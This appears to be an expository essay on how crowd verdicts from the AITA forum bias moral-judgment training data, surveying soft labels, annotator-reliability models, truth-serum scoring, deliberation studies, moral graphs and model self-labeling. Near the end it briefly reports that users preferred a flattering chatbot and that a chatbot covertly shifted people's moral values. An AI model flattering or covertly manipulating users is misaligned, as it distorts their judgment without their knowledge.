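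Age, income or country may matter more. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 language models how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101, a quarter of them written about AITA titles. It compared their answers with those of 100 paid workers. For every model, the best-matching age group was under 40. The best-matching income was $75,000 to $100,000 for eight models but under $30,000 for the other three, so the evidence that models agree more with wealthier people is mixed. With only 100 workers, each group was also small.

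Galarnyk and colleagues had to ask the dataset's creators for the workers' demographic details. These details are harder to get for AITA because most commenters never state their age or gender. Even with complete details, reweighting assumes that the people in a group who comment think like those who don't. If men who privately think YTA stay silent, giving more weight to the men who wrote NTA makes the label worse.

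### Keeping the disagreement

A *soft label* is a training target that keeps the whole distribution of verdicts. If a thread has 12 NTA comments and 8 YTA comments, the target is 60% NTA and 40% YTA instead of NTA alone. This avoids the further exaggeration caused by training only on the winning verdict.

Ordinary models output one probability per verdict, which can be ambiguous. A probability of 0.5 for NTA could mean that the predicted vote is an even split, or that it is nearly unanimous with the winning side uncertain. Lourie and colleagues distinguish these cases with a Dirichlet-multinomial layer.

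For each verdict *j*, the model outputs a positive number α<sub>*j*</sub>. Let *A* be the sum of these numbers. The expected share of verdict *j* is α<sub>*j*</sub>/*A*, and a larger *A* means less uncertainty in the predicted shares. Outputs of 6 for NTA and 4 for YTA predict 60% NTA, give or take about 15 percentage points. Outputs of 60 and 40 narrow that margin to about 5 points.

To train the model, researchers need the probability that it assigns to the verdicts in a thread. This can be built up one comment at a time. The first comment is NTA with probability 6/10. If it is, add 1 to the number for NTA and to the total, so the next comment is NTA with probability 7/11. For *N* comments, of which *Y*<sub>*j*</sub> give verdict *j*, multiplying all these probabilities together gives

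Γ(*A*) / Γ(*A* + *N*) × ∏<sub>*j*</sub> Γ(α<sub>*j*</sub> + *Y*<sub>*j*</sub>) / Γ(α<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here ∏ is the product over all the verdicts, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the model.

The formula adds 1 after each comment because each judgment is evidence of opinion on the post. It would also describe commenters who copy each other, since each NTA would then make the next one more likely. The final tally isn't enough to tell which happened.

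Lourie and colleagues compared four ways of training on the same threads. The table shows the cross-entropy between each method's predictions and the forum's distribution of verdicts, where lower is better.

| Training target | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Winning verdict only | 1.081 | 1.043 |
| Soft label | 1.053 | 1.027 |
| Each judgment as a separate example | 1.074 | 1.045 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.059 | 1.027 |

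Soft labels and the Dirichlet-multinomial layer both helped a little. Giving all five verdicts equal probability would score 1.609, and Lourie and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor would score 0.735. Treating each judgment as a separate example probably did worse because some threads have thousands more judgments than others and dominate the training.

All these scores measure success at predicting the forum's verdicts. In the invented thread, the soft label would be 86% NTA. It preserves posted disagreement but can't recover any that people kept to themselves. A Dirichlet-multinomial model could even assign high confidence to the 86% if similar posts keep producing it.

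### Scoring judges by their agreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into *noise*, which comes from things like inattention or unclear instructions, and *signal*, which comes from people's different beliefs and experiences. Conforming verdicts don't fit either category well, because they can be careful and consistent yet fail to express what the person believes.

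Dataset makers often try to remove noise by estimating how reliable each judge is. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method starts with a provisional answer for every item, such as the majority label. It estimates how often each judge gives each label when the provisional answer is something else, uses these error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A later, related method, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), assumes that on each item a judge either gives the correct label or "spams", picking a label without regard to the item.

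Neither method has known correct verdicts to check against, so judges score high mainly by agreeing with others. Suppose one commenter always posts the popular verdict, and the method estimates her accuracy at 95%. Another posts his honest opinion, which differs from the crowd's in three cases out of ten, and gets 70%. In a simple two-verdict version of the Dawid-Skene model, a judge with accuracy *a* gets a weight of log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), so the conformist's verdict counts about three and a half times as much as the honest one. If conformity distorted the labels, this correction distorts them further.

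Lourie and colleagues used MACE to vet the paid workers who compared pairs of actions for the companion dataset to Scruples. These workers had no forum thread to copy verdicts from, but the vetting could still have excluded careful people with unusual moral views, along with those who clicked at random.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) address part of this problem with NUTMEG, a method that allows each group of annotators its own correct answer. They simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods became worse at recovering the minority's opinion but remained accurate for the majority. Estimates of the annotators' reliability had an average correlation with their true reliability of 0.58 using MACE, an older method, and 0.81 using NUTMEG.

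NUTMEG needs enough annotators from each group. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinion with 92% accuracy. At 10%, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 labels per item. On real data, NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of how polite people found a text, but made no significant difference to predictions of offensiveness.

To use NUTMEG on AITA, a researcher would first have to decide which groups matter and find out who belongs to them. People who grandstand aren't a demographic group. If members of each group follow the crowd, NUTMEG would treat their shared answer as sincere.

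Another approach is to predict each annotator's judgments separately. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models that use one shared representation of the text but have a separate output for each annotator. Across seven yes-or-no tasks, these models did as well as or better than models trained on combined labels. Their uncertainty also matched the annotators' disagreement more closely.

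With enough verdicts from each regular AITA commenter, such a model could estimate what they would have written in threads where they didn't comment. That would help if they were asleep when a post went up, but less if they avoid commenting when they disagree, because the model would learn only from the threads where they chose to comment.

### Favouring verdicts that opposed groups share

A ranking can also reward comments that people with different views both like. Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on X, uses a version of this idea. In simplified form, its algorithm predicts a person's rating of a note as

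μ + *i*<sub>person</sub> + *i*<sub>note</sub> + *f*<sub>person</sub> × *f*<sub>note</sub>

where μ is the average rating, *i*<sub>person</sub> is how generous the rater usually is, and the product of the two *f* terms measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*<sub>note</sub>, is approval that shared viewpoints don't explain, and the system favours notes with a high value.

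Averaging approval rates across groups of readers stops the largest group from deciding every verdict. Suppose 100 younger and 20 older readers see two AITA comments. The first gets upvotes from 90 younger readers and 2 older ones, and the second gets upvotes from 60 younger readers and 12 older ones. The first has more votes, 92 to 72, but its average approval across the two groups is 50%, compared with 60% for the second.

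This could reduce the rewards for pleasing one faction, but AITA has no obvious factions, and outsiders couldn't calculate the ranking because votes are anonymous. It also wouldn't remove a pressure that affects everyone. If nobody in either group wants to be seen defending a man who cheated on his wife, both groups will appear to condemn him unanimously.

### Removing outraged comments

Removing the angriest comments corrects labels less than a dataset maker might expect, even if some commenters perform outrage for approval. A label based on counting verdicts already ignores tone, so the filter changes it only by removing the verdicts of people who sounded angry.

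Suppose a thread has 60 NTA comments and 40 YTA comments, and a filter removes 10% of the NTA comments and 30% of the YTA comments because it classifies them as outraged. That leaves 54 NTA and 28 YTA comments, so the NTA share rises from 60% to 66%. If the angry commenters meant what they wrote, the filter has introduced a bias.

Justified anger may also be useful evidence about the case. When a poster describes humiliating a child in public, many sincere readers will be angry, and their anger roughly reflects how serious they think the act was. A filter that removes their comments leaves the verdicts of people who cared less, and it can't distinguish sincere anger from performed anger.

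Filtering makes more sense when researchers train a chatbot on the comments' text, because the chatbot could learn to imitate the insults. Even then, they can keep the verdict and discard the wording. They could also record anger separately and check whether angry comments receive more votes than calm ones with the same verdict. Goyal and colleagues found that toxicity was a poor predictor of high scores in the communities they studied, which suggests that a general toxicity filter would do little to remove the influence of popularity.

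### Working backwards to private opinion

Verdicts that are missing because people stayed silent need a different kind of correction. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) studied a similar problem with film ratings, where low ratings are missing because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. They divide each observation by the chance of observing it. If only one in four people with a certain opinion gives a rating, each of those ratings counts as four.

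One test of the correction started with a complete set of ratings and hid about 95% of them, with each rating's chance of being hidden depending on its value. The visible ratings were then used to estimate the accuracy of two prediction methods. Without the correction, the estimated average errors were 0.011 for the first method and 0.173 for the second. The true errors were 0.102 and 0.026, so the missing ratings had made the worse method look better. With the correction, the average estimates matched the true errors.

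The same arithmetic works on the invented thread with 240 votes for NTA and 10 for YTA. Each NTA comment drew four times as many votes as each YTA comment, so dividing the 240 NTA votes by 4 gives a split of 60 to 10. Everyone in the majority commented, but only 25% of the minority did, so dividing the 10 YTA votes by 0.25 gives 40 and restores the private split of 60 to 40.

The first division requires no outside information, because anyone can count the comments. The second depends on a number that the thread doesn't contain:

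| Assumed share of dissenters who comment | Estimated dissenters | Estimated private split (NTA–YTA) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 86–14 |
| 70% | 14 | 81–19 |
| 50% | 20 | 75–25 |
| 25% | 40 | 60–40 |
| 15% | 67 | 47–53 |

A researcher who wrongly assumes a speaking rate of 50% would estimate a 75 to 25 split. At 15%, the apparent minority would be the majority. All these estimates fit the visible thread equally well, so a more careful statistical analysis of the same comments can't show which is right.

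Schnabel and colleagues knew the chance that each rating would be visible in their test because they had hidden some of the ratings. When people choose what to rate, researchers have to estimate those chances. For AITA, the rough comparison between commenters and private judges suggested that about 70% of the minority would speak if silence explained the whole gap. Correcting for that would change an 86–14 split only to 81–19. But the 70% figure comes from unusually contested posts and from judges who weren't AITA users, so it could be far off for a lopsided thread.

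Even with the correct rate, the estimate for a single thread is noisy. If 7 or 13 dissenters had happened to comment instead of 10, dividing by 0.25 would have given an estimate of 28 or 52 dissenters, and an NTA share of 68% or 54%. If none had commented, the estimate would be zero whatever rate was used. When five readers privately dissent and each has a 25% chance of commenting, none of them comments in about a quarter of threads. The correction is therefore least useful for threads that look unanimous, which are the ones a strict agreement filter selects.

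Scaling up the minority also assumes that dissenters stayed silent rather than switching sides. If some of them posted NTA against their own judgment, the researcher would have to move comments from NTA to the other side instead. That requires knowing the rate of switching, which is also unknown, and some dissenters may have stayed silent while others switched in the same thread.

Researchers need data from outside the forum's public record to estimate these rates. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small set of unbiased ratings to correct the estimated chances in a much larger biased set. The equivalent for AITA would be private verdicts from people who read a thread, including those who don't comment. These verdicts would have to cover different kinds of posts, since a reader who would defend someone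 for skipping a wedding might say nothing in defence of someone who had an affair.

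## Collecting judgments privately, or training without crowd labels

Researchers could train on private verdicts alone instead of using them to correct forum labels. The posts would still come from AITA, so the stories would be just as one-sided. But the judges wouldn't earn karma or read the thread before giving their verdicts.

### Paying people to judge alone

To collect judgments privately, researchers choose the population whose opinion they want, such as US adults or AITA readers, and invite a random sample of it. Each person reads a post without its comments, votes or flair. They then say whether the poster did anything wrong and, separately, whether the other party did, which avoids the double meaning of NTA. They can also answer "I can't tell." Finally, they write a sentence or two explaining their answers.

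Written explanations help researchers catch raters who misread the post. When Chen and colleagues made explanations optional, raters wrote one for 64% of their judgments. Making them compulsory would produce one for every judgment, but some raters would probably pick whichever verdict is easier to defend in writing. Locking the verdict before asking for the explanation should prevent this on the first post, but not once raters know the question is coming.

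Chen and colleagues paid each participant £1.95 for judging two dilemmas, which took a median of 14 minutes, or about £1 per verdict. At that price, the 20,000 private verdicts in the training experiment proposed earlier would cost about £20,000. Ten verdicts on each of the 32,766 stories in Scruples would cost about £320,000, before the recruitment platform's fees. Labelling alone should be cheaper, because these participants judged every dilemma twice and filled in personality questionnaires. A random sample would cost more, because research pools like theirs consist of people who signed up to take surveys.

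Ten verdicts per post are enough for training on thousands of posts, but they give only a rough estimate of opinion on any single post. If opinion is split 60–40, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 100 raters, or about £94 per post.

Raters who answer privately still have an audience, since a researcher will read their answers. Someone who thinks a wife should obey her husband may not want to say so to university researchers, even anonymously. Raters may also try to guess what the researchers hope to find.

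Quality checks can create a stronger pressure to agree. For the short scenarios in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues had several workers label each item and discarded items that fell below a threshold of agreement, such as four workers out of five. They also asked the scenario writers to go by what a typical American would think, which meant predicting other people's judgments. If a worker's pay or access to future tasks depends on matching the others, the worker has a financial incentive to agree, much as AITA commenters can gain karma by agreeing.

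A consensus check can mislead even when every rater is honest. Suppose private opinion on a post is split 60–40 and five people judge it independently. At least four of them will agree 42% of the time, so the check will pass many such posts as clear cases. In about a fifth of those, the label will be the minority's view.

### Rewarding honest answers

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward raters without paying them to agree, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how other raters will answer. An answer then earns

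log(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Raters earn a separate score for predicting accurately.

Suppose 70% of raters say a poster is at fault, but on average they expected 80% to say so. "At fault" scores log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. "Not at fault" scores log(0.30/0.20), or +0.41, because 30% chose it and raters expected only 20%.

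Raters don't know the shares in advance, and their own opinion is a clue to what others think, so it doesn't follow that everyone should answer "not at fault". Suppose they all know that posts like this come in two equally common kinds, one where 90% of people privately blame the poster and one where 70% do. A rater who blames the poster should think the 90% kind slightly more likely (56%) and predict that 81% will agree. A rater who doesn't blame the poster should give the 90% kind a 25% chance and predict that 75% will say "at fault". If the post is really of the 70% kind, these predictions average 79%, which is close to the example.

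The table shows the score each rater can expect if everyone else is honest:

| Private opinion | Answers "at fault" | Answers "not at fault" |
|---|---|---|
| At fault | **+0.01** | −0.20 |
| Not at fault | −0.07 | **+0.12** |

Both raters do best by telling the truth, even if one is in the minority and would lose by joining the majority. On AITA, people often have an incentive to side with the majority instead of saying what they think.

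The result depends on raters starting from the same background beliefs, forming their opinions independently, and expecting others to be honest. It also requires a large group of raters who care more about the score than about whatever tempts them to lie.

The method has worked in at least one setting where researchers could detect lies. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying participants by their scores made them answer more truthfully. Moral verdicts are harder to test this way, because researchers can't invent an opinion that no rater could hold.

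The Overcoming Bias post *Surprising Popularity* objects that such methods reward people for coordinating, and reward truth only when truth is the easiest thing to coordinate on. Raters who know AITA could easily coordinate by giving the verdict they think the forum would give. If they all do this and predict that the others will too, their predictions will be very accurate. The post suggests keeping raters apart, asking them at random times and wording questions in unusual ways. Removing the forum's language from the stories might help for the same reason.

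### The "surprisingly popular" answer

The same two questions can also produce a single answer for the whole group. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes picking whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. In the example, this rule picks "not at fault", although 70% said the opposite.

The rule makes more sense for a question with a known answer. Most people in one of the studies wrongly said yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no expected to be outnumbered, presumably because they knew that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people don't know this. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than predicted, so the rule picked "no".

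Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule works for ideal raters. People vote for an answer when their evidence makes it likely enough, so an answer gets a larger share of votes if it is correct than if it is wrong. Raters who aren't certain whether it is correct predict a share between those two. The average prediction for the correct answer is therefore too low, unless everyone votes for it. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the correct answer, even with ideal raters.

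Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals, its best result, but by only 14% on general knowledge.

The researchers could look up the answers to all of these questions. The proof also assumes that a correct answer exists and that raters have evidence about it. In the AITA example, the two kinds of post differ only in how many people blame the poster. The rule can show that the post belongs to the 70% kind, so opinion is milder than raters expected, but it can't show that the poster did nothing wrong. Overcoming Bias lists the morality of abortion among the topics the method could apply to, since nobody needs to know the answer to run it, but without a known answer nobody would find out if the result was wrong.

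A reader's comment quoted on the blog describes how the rule could fail. People who believe a fringe idea know that most others reject it, but most others may not realise how many people believe it. Suppose 10% of raters think it was fine for a poster to read his wife's diary, and they correctly predict that 10% will say so. The other 90% predict 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, well below the actual 10%, so "not at fault" is surprisingly popular and the rule overturns a 90% majority.

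The truth serum can't show that a moral answer is right either, since it rewards a rater for honestly reporting a prejudice. A surprising result also doesn't prove that public talk has misled people about each other's views. In the example with two kinds of post, the raters reasoned perfectly and still overestimated the share blaming the poster by 9 points.

### Letting people discuss the case

Private verdicts can be hasty. A rater who hears someone defend the sister might notice something they had missed about the family dinner, so a dataset maker might prefer verdicts that people reach after discussion.

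*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how preparation affects such discussions. The study put 1,173 Americans into 391 anonymous groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, each participant spent seven minutes either talking to a chatbot, writing down their thoughts or watching an unrelated video. The researchers told the chatbot to ask about the participant's view and the opposing one without taking sides.

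A language model then scored each message for qualities such as how well it justified its position. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and the benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. Private reflection therefore doesn't guarantee a more balanced verdict.

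Opinions within the groups also moved closer together. On a seven-point scale, the distance between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.37 points in the video groups and 0.56 in the chatbot groups. Every group held a discussion, so the experiment can't show how much opinions would have converged without one.

Agreement after a discussion may come from good arguments or from a wish to get along. The participants were anonymous, but they were writing for two other people. The quarter who sent the most messages earned a $2 bonus, though nobody had told them how the researchers would measure engagement. They gave their final opinions in a survey rather than in the chat, so at least some of the change was probably sincere. But people who have just conceded a point in public may want to stay consistent in the survey.

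Small separate groups limit the damage from conformity. If opinion is split 60–40 and people form random groups of three, 72% of groups will have one member who disagrees with the other two. Even if every such person gives in, the verdicts shift only to 65–35, because the less common view has a majority in some groups. The change could be much larger in a single long thread, where such shifts can accumulate.

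Discussion costs more than judging alone. Li and colleagues paid $20 an hour for sessions of about 30 minutes, so three considered opinions on one topic cost around $30. Their topics were public policies, which many people already have views on, so the results may differ for a stranger's family quarrel. Researchers who try this with AITA posts should collect private verdicts both before and after the discussion so they can tell what the group changed.

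### Collecting values instead of verdicts

Another option is to ask people what matters in a situation rather than who was wrong. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) does this with a method called moral graph elicitation, tested on 500 people chosen to match the US population in age, sex and politics.

Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about how the chatbot should respond. If someone gave a slogan, it asked about real choices they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. The result was a "values card", a short list of things to look for when choosing. For the AITA dinner, a card might list signs that the sister feels shut out and ways for the host to be honest without humiliating her.

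GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the best values. If people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, D also gains from A's support. Women who had had or considered an abortion expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other. It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This suggests that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand, although this is only one value on one question.

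Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph, but satisfaction is weak evidence of honesty. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are hard to fake, because describing what you attend to takes practice at living by the value. Asking for such a description may stop people from repeating slogans, but a person who wants to look good can still describe an admirable habit they don't have. This may even be easier than giving a false verdict, since almost any value sounds good when no one has to give anything up for it.

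The majority also keeps a role, because its votes determine the arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that those votes may depend on how persuasive GPT-4's stories are. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), an experiment with 53 people, gives some reason for concern. Short conversations with a chatbot instructed to shift moral judgments did shift them, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't notice the attempt. A control chatbot produced no change, so interviews don't necessarily influence people, but researchers should check whether theirs do.

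A list of values also doesn't settle a case, because two people can both care about honesty and kindness and still disagree about the man and his sister. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on their graph, so it is unclear what verdicts such a model would give.

### Letting a model label the data itself

Some researchers try to do without human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization on four openly available models. These were base models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training as chatbots. The algorithm looks for a set of labels with a high value of

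α × Σ log *p*(label | text, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to one label given the others, and α sets how much this counts. A contradiction would be labelling A as better than B and also B as better than A.

The search begins with a few random labels. The algorithm proposes a label for another item, or a new label for one it has already labeled, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that makes the total worse, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The researchers can then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

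On 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, these labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models. The same models did no better after fine-tuning on human labels. On four parts of ETHICS, models fine-tuned on their own labels matched those fine-tuned on human labels in most tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller Llama model, went from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two experiences was more pleasant.

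Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models already have considerable moral reasoning ability. The results do show that a model can reproduce the human labels without seeing them during the search. But the model is still scored against those labels, so if the workers share a prejudice, a model that rejects it scores lower than one that shares it.

The base models' training data may also include years of AITA threads and even the ETHICS dataset, which has been public since 2020. Mistral 7B's agreement on commonsense morality rose from 67% to 96%, which could reflect moral understanding, memorization of the dataset, or familiarity with how such stories usually end. Removing human labels from the last step does not remove the influence of any human verdicts in the earlier training data.

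The formula could even exaggerate agreement. Suppose people split 60–40 on a certain kind of post, and nothing in the text predicts who thinks what. If the labels follow that split, the model's average log probability per label can't exceed about −0.67. If every label is NTA, the average can approach 0. The algorithm will therefore favor unanimous labels unless they create a contradiction. This matters little on clear cases, but on contested ones it would hide the disagreement that soft labels preserve.

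A better test would compare the labels with private verdicts on new posts, and would ideally use a base model trained without Reddit data.

### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down how they want a chatbot to behave and have a model apply those instructions. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, does this with a short list of principles. As Klingefjord and colleagues explain, a language model uses the list to compare possible answers, and these comparisons serve as training data. Nobody votes on individual cases, so upvotes can't determine the training targets.

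The people who write the principles still bring in their own views, and a public process can reintroduce the wish for broad approval. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public proposed principles and voted on them, and the process favoured those with the widest support. One resulting statement was that the AI should always do the right thing, which everyone can approve of partly because it doesn't specify what the model should do.

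Vague principles leave most of the judgment to the model that applies them. "Respect people's relationships" favours the sister, and "let hosts choose their guests" favours her brother. If the list doesn't rank them, the model has to rely on what it learned from other text. Klingefjord and colleagues warn that a model asked to judge what is "good" or "wise" may fall back on average values, or on values that its training data unfairly favours. For everyday conflicts, that data may well include AITA.

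Human ratings can more directly reintroduce a reward for winning approval. In Anthropic's original method, AI feedback replaced human judgments about harmful answers, but people still rated answers for helpfulness. Someone who describes a fight with their sister may find an answer helpful because it says they were right. In the experiment on flattery described earlier, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better than the critical one's.

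Ratings can also favour some groups' opinions over others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven reward models, also called preference models, by having them rate possible replies to public opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched the public overall, but they matched demographic groups in a similar order of closeness, with an average correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting them to take a particular group's perspective didn't remove their biases. The paper didn't trace the pattern to particular raters, so some of it could come from the language models that the reward models were built on.

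Developers could make ratings depend less on approval by asking raters whether an answer follows a stated principle rather than whether they like it. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest something similar for their moral graph, where people or a model would rate how well each answer fits the relevant value. Raters would still have to decide what a principle means in a particular dispute, and those who like the verdict may be quicker to conclude that it follows the principle.
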